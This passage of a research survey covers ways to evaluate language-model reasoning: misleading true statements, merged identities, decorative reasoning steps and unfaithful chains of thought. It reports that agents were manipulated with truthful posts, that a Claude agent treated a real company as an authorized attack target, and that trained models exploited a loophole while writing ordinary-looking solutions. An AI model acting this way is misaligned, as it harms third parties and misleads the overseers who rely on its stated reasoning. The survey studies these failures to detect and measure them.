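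Labeling steps by function would help separate the two. ReasonDiag already does this, with "self-checking" as one of eight categories, and an evaluator could exempt steps in that category from penalty. But a model could then pad its solutions with checks. A stricter rule would exempt a check only if it tests a step that the answer relies on and could have exposed a mistake. Ana's addition qualifies because it would not give 20 if her change were wrong, but repeating "20 − 12 = 8" would not.

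Under this rule, even the remark about 12 could be relevant. Four pens at a whole number of dollars each must cost an even amount, so an odd total would reveal an error in the multiplication. If Ana had written "12 is even, as the price of four pens must be", the line would have been a weak check on her answer.

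## True statements that together suggest something false

A premise graph covers only the conclusions that a text states. If a writer leaves the conclusion for the reader to draw, an evaluator has no written step to check. That conclusion can be false even when all the sentences are true, and a claim-level verifier will then pass every sentence.

True statements that together suggest something false are usually more harmful than padding. The remark that 12 is even wastes a little of the reader's time, but it doesn't give anyone a false belief about Ana's change. In the cases below, the claims are true and on topic, but the way they are combined is misleading.

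### What readers infer

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) defines a misleading text as one whose content is factually correct but whose implied meaning is false or unsupported. In one of its examples, John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her. Most readers will assume that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, that assumption is false, even though both stated facts are true.

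Splitting the sentence produces one claim about the fight and another about the decision, but loses the order in which they happened. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a method of splitting text can preserve its truth but not what it implies.

A statement can follow from the evidence and still mislead, so entailment checks don't solve this problem. Suppose the only evidence is that tariffs on France will rise by 10 percent. It follows that tariffs on either France or some other European countries will rise by 10 percent, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. But a reader would infer that other countries might face the increase, which the evidence doesn't support.

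Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list the inferences that readers are likely to draw from a claim, then checking those too. The claim's score would be the share of these inferences that the evidence supports. They haven't tested the idea. The score would have the same weakness as factual precision, because one seriously false inference among ten would lower the score by only a tenth.

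### MontageLie

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether evaluators notice when true events appear in the wrong order. In their example, the true account is that Mike is violent, Amy breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. The misleading version makes the outing seem to provoke the violence, which shifts some of the blame onto Amy.

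The MontageLie benchmark starts from 1,303 accurate summaries of television episodes and literary texts. For each one, GPT-4o-mini wrote four versions that describe the same events in a different order. The difficulty depends on the shuffle degree, the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. It is between 0.80 and 0.90 at the easy level, where the order is nearly reversed, and between 0.05 and 0.15 at the extreme level, where most of the order is intact.

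Two annotators checked 200 of the reordered texts. They found that the reordering had changed the meaning in 96 to 100 percent of cases and left the events unaltered in 98 to 100 percent, depending on the level. The labels therefore seem reliable, though text written by a model may differ from misleading text written by people.

Each evaluator scored summaries against their sources. The detection score below is the probability, in percent, that an accurate summary scores higher than a reordered one, so guessing would get 50.

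| Evaluator | Unit judged | Easy | Extreme | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Claim | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole summary | 65.80 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | Claims and their order | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as its formula predicts. Reordering events doesn't change which claims have support, so S/T stays the same. A better verifier wouldn't help, because it would correctly find each event in the source.

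GPT-4o-mini also did the checking inside FActScore, so comparing the FActScore and GPT-4o-mini rows shows the effect of splitting summaries into separate claims. The model had some ability to detect the changes when given whole summaries, but none when given separate claims. Even with whole summaries, it would rank the misleading version higher in more than a third of comparisons. Current models are much stronger and might do better.

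Zheng and colleagues also retold the accurate summaries with devices such as flashbacks, and the evaluators gave these versions similar scores. The researchers interpret this as robustness to different ways of telling a story. That interpretation is reasonable for the models that read whole summaries, but FActScore ignores order even when it matters.

### DoveScore

Zheng and colleagues' own metric, DoveScore, adds a check of event order to the usual check of claims.

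1. A language model splits the summary into event claims, which have a place in time, and descriptive claims, such as "Octopuses have three hearts".
2. It checks each claim against the source. The supported shares are S_E for events and S_D for descriptions.
3. It lists the supported events in the order the source gives them and again in the order the summary gives them. The order score, S_O, is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists.

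If α is the share of all claims that are event claims, then

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D.

Suppose a summary of Amy's story makes three event claims and one descriptive claim, all true, but puts the outing before the violence and the breakup. Two of the three pairs of events are then in the wrong order, so S_O is 1/3. The DoveScore is 3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.5, while factual precision is 1.

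On MontageLie, DoveScore averaged 14.8 points higher than FActScore and 8.6 points higher than AlignScore. But it averaged only one point higher than GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary, and both whole-summary judges in the table did better than DoveScore at the extreme level. DoveScore's clearer advantage is that comparing the two lists of events shows which ones have moved.

The formula helps explain the weak result at the extreme level. DoveScore weights every pair of events equally, much as factual precision weights every claim equally. Ten events form 45 pairs, so swapping two neighboring events lowers the order score by only 1/45, or about 2 percent, even if the swap makes a cause look like an effect.

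Padding also still raises the score. Adding six true descriptive claims to the summary of Amy's story lowers α from 3/4 to 3/10 and increases the score from 0.5 to 0.8, although the events remain in the wrong order.

### One biography of two people

True claims about different people can also mislead when a reader thinks they are about the same person. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley that Llama-13b-chat wrote. The biography combines the birth year of a swimmer of that name, 1936, with the death year of an American football coach of the same name, 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100 percent even though it describes a man who never existed.

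Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages retrieved for a name and asked for a biography. The passages often covered more than one person, and the models sometimes combined details about different people in one biography.

Their revised metric, D-FActScore, changes how the verifier chooses its evidence:

1. It groups the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
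2. It finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
3. It checks every claim in the group against that page alone.

Suppose a biography contains six facts about the swimmer and four about the coach. If it reads like the life of one man, all ten claims form one group. The swimmer's page is the best match and supports six of them, so the score is 6/10. If the text makes clear that there are two Dick Hanleys, the claims form two groups and the score is 10/10.

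Human annotators applied both metrics to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text appears to describe | People the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama ranked above Tulu on FActScore but below it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at telling people apart. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the change in ranking shows that the metric can determine which model looks more accurate.

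An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did but missed some of the merging. On the same Llama biographies, the two metrics differed by 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 points in the human evaluation.

Merged identities have also caused harm outside experiments. In 2025, a First Nation near Halifax canceled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google AI summary wrongly described him as a sex offender. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reports that the summary had mixed his biography with that of another man with the same last name. MacIsaac is seeking $1.5 million from Google, and no court had tested his claims by May 2026, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*. Ordinary fact-checking could have caught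 this error if each claim kept his full name, but full names wouldn't distinguish the two Dick Hanleys.

D-FActScore corrects only mistakes about identity. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that it would miss a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and the false link between them disappears when the splitter drops the word "because".

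### Agents that draw their own conclusions

Language models can also draw false conclusions from true statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated social media environment. Agents read posts that were individually truthful, then judged whether the posts supported a rumor about a real news event. The 1,090 rumors were false or unverified, and the posts did not establish them.

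Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumors more than 65 percent of the time. Newer models were often less susceptible. Acceptance fell from 91.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to 76.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 42.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate of any model tested. The experiment didn't include the strongest current models.

Consulting more agents helped little. When five agents voted, the majority accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 percent of the rumors, depending on the group of models. A separate judge that read both the posts and the agents' reports accepted between 57.7 and 69.5 percent. All the agents had read the same posts, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

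Hu and colleagues also cite an incident that Anthropic reported. A Claude agent in a cybersecurity exercise concluded that a real company was an authorized target. It reasoned that the company's name resembled the fictional target's and that the company's systems were accessible from the exercise network, but neither fact established that the agent had permission.

The proposed defense, Grounded Monitor, uses a language model to classify how each post relates to the claim. It raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote the claim but no single post would establish it. For example, reports of delayed flights and crowded terminals might suggest that an airport has closed, but an accurate official notice would establish that it has. The alarm went off for 91.1 percent of the misleading sets of posts and 4.4 percent of ordinary reports in chronological order.

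That comparison overstates how well the monitor works. Hu and colleagues also built sets of posts around true claims, using the same procedure as for the rumors. The monitor found direct support in only 38.8 percent of these sets, so it would probably raise an alarm for many of the rest. It checks each post separately and misses cases where several posts establish a claim together. Two altitude readings can show that a plane descended rapidly, though neither does so alone. A premise graph could record this joint support.

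The monitor improved the agents' decisions about whether to accept 158 rumors and 80 true claims. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points across four models, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when Hu and colleagues used fictional names and newly written posts. Final accuracy was higher in the second test, at 68.3 to 76.8 percent, but an agent that accepted nothing would be right 66 percent of the time (158/238). The agents also got the option to answer "uncertain" at the same time as the warning, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the warning itself contributed.

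### Why deletion may not repair the text

Deleting filler improves a padded answer, but it would not fix the misleading account of Amy's story, where every event is relevant and the events need to be put back in order. Deleting the facts about the coach would fix the biography of Dick Hanley, as would adding a few words to distinguish the two men. But a relevance filter would have no reason to delete those facts, since each is about a man named Dick Hanley.

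Hu and colleagues tested deletion on six small models by removing the post that, on its own, most increased a model's belief in the rumor. This changed the verdict from acceptance to rejection in 15.5 percent of cases, compared with 4.8 percent when they removed another post at random. The models had accepted the rumor in only about 60 percent of cases, so the targeted deletion reversed roughly a quarter of the acceptances. In the rest, the remaining posts were still enough for the model to accept the rumor.

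Sometimes true statements mislead because they omit something. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a benchmark on company reports, gives the example of a company that attributes its growth to customer demand without mentioning that it recorded revenue too early. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions among language models, notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even if there are many of them.

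A filter designed to remove padding could make a text more misleading by removing caveats. An evaluator may mistake a caveat for a digression if it judges the caveat separately from the claim it qualifies. In the reproduction of Meta's experiment, nearly half of the claims the relevance filter removed should have been kept.

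## Steps the model writes but does not use

Judges and premise graphs rely only on the written text, so finding decorative steps, which the model writes but does not use, takes experiments on the model itself. Zhao and colleagues developed a score based on such experiments and applied it to eleven models, the largest with about a trillion parameters. They found that steps with almost no effect on the answer were common, even in large models.

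### The True-Thinking Score

Their True-Thinking Score treats each sentence of the reasoning as a step. To score one, Zhao and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They let the model finish its reasoning and record its answer.
2. They cut the reasoning off just after the step, add the words "The final result is", and read off the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. This is its confidence.
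3. They change each number in the step by 1, 2 or 3 and measure the confidence again.
4. They change the numbers in all the earlier steps as well, then repeat the comparison between the original step and the altered one.

The score is the average size of the two changes in confidence:

score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

Suppose two models both wrote Ana's solution to the pen problem, and we want to score the line "20 − 12 = 8". The confidences in this example are invented.

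| Model | Earlier steps | Confidence in 8 after "20 − 12 = 8" | Confidence in 8 after "20 − 12 = 10" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Intact | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.002 |
| A | Altered | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.004 |
| B | Intact | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| B | Altered | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

For model A, the line scores (0.002 + 0.004)/2 = 0.003. Zhao and colleagues treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative, so this line counts as decorative. For model B, the same line scores (0.35 + 0.40)/2 = 0.375 and clearly affects the answer.

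The second comparison is needed because a model can often get the answer from the earlier steps alone. A line that checks the subtraction may have no effect when the subtraction is right, but correct the model's answer when it is wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that the two changes often differed a lot for the same step. They ignore the direction of each change because a model can also use a step that leads it away from the right answer.

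The 0.005 threshold is a matter of judgment, since the score is continuous. It seems cautious, at least for one Nemotron model. In a later experiment on that model, steps scoring up to 0.03 behaved much like steps scoring zero.

### How many steps score low

On the MATH competition problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer such steps, but Kimi-K2.6 had more than the Nemotron model despite being several times larger.

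When a 7-billion-parameter model solved AIME problems, its steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4 percent scored above 0.3. Many steps therefore fall between clearly decorative and clearly influential. Low-scoring and high-scoring steps also alternate within a solution, so a reader can't just skip the beginning or the end.

Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. Zhao and colleagues sorted the steps with simple text rules, classifying almost any step with a digit or an equation as a calculation unless it contained a phrase such as "check" or "therefore". Calculations are probably also the most common kind of step in a mathematics solution, so their large share of the low-scoring steps doesn't mean that a calculation is more likely than another step to be decorative.

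### Logical need and causal use

Even so, the result shows why a decorative step isn't always redundant. A written proof may need a calculation, such as Ana's multiplication, even if it had no effect on the model's answer.

| | The model uses the step | The model does not use the step |
|---|---|---|
| **The argument needs it** | Altering "4 × 3 = 12" changes the model's answer | The model answers 8 whatever that line contains |
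| **The argument does not need it** | A final check saves the model from an earlier error | The model answers 8 with or without "12 is even" |

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from logic. A strong model evaluates a long expression built from "and", "or" and "not", and it would get the right answer if restarted from any point in its reasoning. The step that works out one part of the expression is logically necessary, but writing it doesn't raise the model's chance of being right, because the model was already almost certain to be right.

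Someone who wants a proof should therefore keep many decorative steps, because deleting them might leave gaps in the argument even if the model's answer stays the same. For someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer, even a complete and correct derivation may be a poor guide.

### Removing low-scoring steps

Zhao and colleagues tested their score by deleting steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions to MATH problems and having the model answer again from the remaining steps. Accuracy held up well when they removed up to half of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring, but fell quickly when they started with the highest-scoring.

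This supports the ranking, although a high-scoring step may sometimes simply state the answer. A model that still has that step could copy the answer without using the rest of the reasoning.

They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of its own solutions with the lower-scoring half of the steps removed. They compared this with two other ways of shortening reasoning. TokenSkip trains on solutions from which another model has deleted unimportant words, and ST-ICL trains on concise solutions that the model wrote after seeing concise examples.

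| Training | Accuracy on MATH | Tokens on MATH | Accuracy on GSM8K | Tokens on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| TokenSkip | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
| ST-ICL | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| Low-scoring steps removed | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

Zhao and colleagues write that this training cut the length of the reasoning by 66 percent, but their table shows a fall from 732 tokens to 488, which is a cut of one third. The 66 percent may have come from the new length, which is about two thirds of the old one. On the GSM8K word problems, the cut was one fifth. The result is still good, since the model lost no accuracy on MATH and gained 11 points on GSM8K.

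### Making a model use or ignore a step

If the score reflects a real difference in how a model treats its steps, that difference should be detectable inside the model. Zhao and colleagues looked for it in the hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token it reads. They averaged the hidden states of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. Adding the result to a step's hidden states should make the model use that step more, and subtracting it should make the model use the step less.

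The researchers ran two tests. In one, the model had answered correctly despite an altered step, and they tried to make it use that step and go wrong. In the other, an altered step had misled the model, and they tried to make it ignore the step and recover. The table shows how often they succeeded on MATH with an adjustment computed from a different competition. A random adjustment of the same size serves as a comparison.

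| Model | Made to use the step | Random | Made to ignore the step | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

The first test gives the better evidence. Random changes often make a model ignore a step, perhaps because they garble it, but they rarely make a model follow a step it had been ignoring. The Llama results are much weaker than the others. Each figure also comes from the layer where the method worked best, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

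The same adjustment helped with decorative self-checks. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which a model wrote a correct check but ignored it and answered wrongly because of earlier errors. Strengthening the check's influence recovered the right answer in up to 51 percent of these cases.

### What an edited step can and cannot reveal

A low score can have several causes, and changing the numbers doesn't always distinguish them. A model given "4 × 3 = 13" may silently correct the mistake, so its confidence in 8 would barely move even though it had paid close attention to the line. Zhao and colleagues also delete steps without numbers instead of editing them, so the scores of a calculation and a plan don't measure quite the same thing.

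Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, consider edits too noisy for these reasons. Instead, they cut off the unedited text after each sentence in turn and record the model's answer and confidence. They discard problems that the model can solve without any reasoning, so easy questions don't account for their results.

The models' confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Gemma-4-26B reached this point after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. Both kept writing, often with phrases that suggested doubt or rechecking, but their answers rarely changed.

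The apparent conflict with Zhao and colleagues, who found that later steps had higher scores on average, arises because the two methods measure different things. One measures how much reading a step adds to the model's confidence, and the other measures how much corrupting the step changes the answer. Suppose a solution has already reached 8 and then adds "So the change is 8 dollars." Reading that sentence adds nothing to the model's confidence, but changing it to "10 dollars" just before the model has to answer could easily change the answer.

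In an editing test, Scalena and colleagues changed half of the numbers that gpt-oss-20b had written after settling on an answer, and the answer stayed the same in 72 percent of cases. So in more than a quarter of cases, editing text that had seemed to have no effect changed the answer. When they changed half of the numbers before that point, only 27 percent of the answers stayed the same. The comparison is uneven, though, because in the second case they also removed all the later text, which might have helped the model recover.

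Another difficulty is that the True-Thinking Score measures a step's effect when the model has to answer immediately. A step that introduces a variable or chooses a method may have no effect at that point but still shape the next ten lines. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some of the ways a step influences an answer.

Du and colleagues avoid this by having the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, then comparing how often it reaches the same final answer as in the original run. In one geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which made no difference. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", which exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching that final answer from about 52 to 94 percent.

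Only about 2 percent of the steps in solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Language models were poor at finding these steps by reading the solutions. Even specially trained models were right in only 8 to 16 percent of their choices when they picked the 0.5 percent of steps they considered most influential in correct solutions to familiar kinds of problem. Because of sampling noise in the measurements, the best achievable figure was about 72 percent. Having a model read the solutions therefore can't yet replace the experiment.

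### When the same information appears twice

Editing one step at a time also underestimates how much a model relies on information it repeats. If a solution gives the price of the pens in three places, changing any one of them may not affect the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports failed experiments in which the model could still recover the right answer from other steps after the researchers altered an important one. The True-Thinking Score partly addresses this problem by altering all the earlier numbers, but it leaves the question intact, so a model can still redo the calculation from that.

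In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. Kimi-K2.5 answered 2 percent of a sample of GSM8K problems correctly when told to give only the answer, and 96 percent when it reasoned first. Deleting a single sentence of that reasoning changed its answer only 1.4 percent of the time. Nearly every sentence therefore looks unused when tested alone, even though the model's accuracy depended heavily on the reasoning as a whole.

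Basu and Chakraborty conclude that this model needs the structure of step-by-step reasoning but not the content of particular steps. It is equally plausible that the steps repeat each other, because a single sentence from the reasoning was enough to get the right answer 91 percent of the time. In contrast, deleting a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88 percent of the time. The share of decorative steps may therefore reflect a model's writing style as much as whether it needs to reason.

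Newer methods try to avoid edited text. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) alters the model's parameters to disrupt the computation behind a step, then measures how much the model's confidence in the answer changes.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a step often contains a number to change and answers are easy to compare. Zhao and colleagues also tested everyday questions, such as where to find magazines alongside other printed works. They had GPT-5 rewrite each step, for example by replacing "bookstores" with "train stations", and again found many low scores and few high ones. But rewriting a sentence may change more than altering a number does, which makes a change in confidence harder to interpret.

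### Does written reasoning change safety decisions?

The issue is more serious when a model decides whether to help with a dangerous request. Its reasoning may list accurate facts about the risks, and a claim-level verifier could confirm every one, but that would not show that the risks influenced the decision.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied this in four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse a request, using the model's hidden state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request the model later refused and one it accepted, the classifier ranked the two correctly 84 to 95 percent of the time. The first word itself had almost no predictive value.

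Predicting a model's decision early doesn't prove that its reasoning had no effect. Some requests are so plainly harmful that a model should reach the same decision with or without reasoning. Ri and colleagues make this point, so they also tested what the reasoning changed.

They first compared each model's usual decision with reasoning on and off, using 32 responses to each request in each mode. The decision stayed the same for 70 to 97 percent of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Reasoning tended to make three of the models more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and it made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both, so the changes were not clear improvements.

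The second test looked at passages where the reasoning appeared to swing from reasons to refuse toward reasons to help, or the reverse. These swings appeared in 15 to 34 percent of the reasoning samples. Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off before and after each swing and generated 100 final responses from each point. Between 71 and 92 percent of the swings had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused. About three quarters came at points where at least 95 percent of the responses already agreed on whether to refuse.

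A swing with no significant effect may still have had some effect, because with 100 responses on each side, a change in the refusal rate from 50 to 60 percent would not count as significant. When a swing did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the decision in the direction of the text, so reasoning about safety can evidently influence these models, although it seldom does.

Existing safety methods did little to change this. SafePath, for example, starts the model's reasoning with a short reminder about safety. With it, Qwen3-8B complied with 68.2 percent of the harmful requests instead of 86.9 percent, but it also refused 13.5 percent of the harmless ones instead of 6.0 percent. Its reasoning contained fewer swings, and fewer that mattered. The reminder seems to have made the model more inclined to refuse without making it better at weighing a request. Ri and colleagues didn't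 test the largest current models, which may behave differently.

A suggestion from the user can also make reasoning irrelevant. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of everyday conflicts in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, and asked for its verdict. Without a hint, 58 percent of its responses contained at least one step that clearly shifted the verdict. When the prompt included a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, that share fell to 15 percent, and the model agreed with the hint 95 percent of the time.

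### Does training on claim checks produce decorative steps?

No known study has shown that training a model against a claim-level verifier causes it to write steps it doesn't use. This is plausible because each supported step gets the same reward whether or not the model uses it. But the available experiments either use a different reward or don't measure whether the steps causally affect the answer.

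The closest study is *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models to answer questions about a supplied passage. When the final answer was right, each sentence of the reasoning earned +1 if a verifier found that the passage supported it and −1 if not. The models learned to write steps that were "correct yet provide no information gain".

That is good evidence of padding, but Nie and colleagues identified these steps by their similarity to earlier sentences. Similarity doesn't show whether a step affects the answer, since a repeated calculation might affect it and a completely new sentence might not. They discouraged repetition with a penalty that grows each time the model returns to the same earlier sentence. Removing the penalty lowered one model's average answer score only from 62.3 to 61.1, so the padding seems to have done little harm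 to the answers.

Training that rewards only correct answers can also reduce the influence of a model's reasoning on its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured influence by cutting the reasoning off at each token and comparing the model's confidence in its answer at that point with its confidence after the full reasoning. Influence fell on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle. Where the reasoning had little influence after training and was hard to follow, a copy of the model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

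Other kinds of training can teach a model, on purpose or by accident, to write reasoning it does not use to reach its answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained on prompts that gave the answer first and asked for plausible reasoning to match. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems with a loophole, such as a correct answer disguised as a problem number. The models learned to exploit the loophole while writing ordinary-looking solutions.

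Developers can directly reward reasoning for its causal influence on the answer. When Yu and colleagues added their measure of this influence to the reward for correct answers, the reasoning regained influence and included more of the specific steps needed to solve the puzzle, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Even this measure could reward padding, because it averages over the whole length of the reasoning. Suppose a model settles on its answer halfway through 100 tokens. If each cut-off point before then counts as 0.5 and each one after it as 0, the average is 0.25. If the model first writes 100 tokens of filler that don't affect its confidence, it settles after 150 of 200 tokens, and the average rises to 0.375. Yu and colleagues don't report that their models learned to pad their reasoning, but they found that influence tended to rise on tasks where the reasoning grew longer.

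Researchers could test whether claim checks produce decorative steps by training two copies of the same model, one rewarded only for correct answers and the other also rewarded for supported steps. Measuring how much each copy's steps influence its answers, before and after training, would separate the effect of the claim checks from the loss of influence that Yu and colleagues saw without them.
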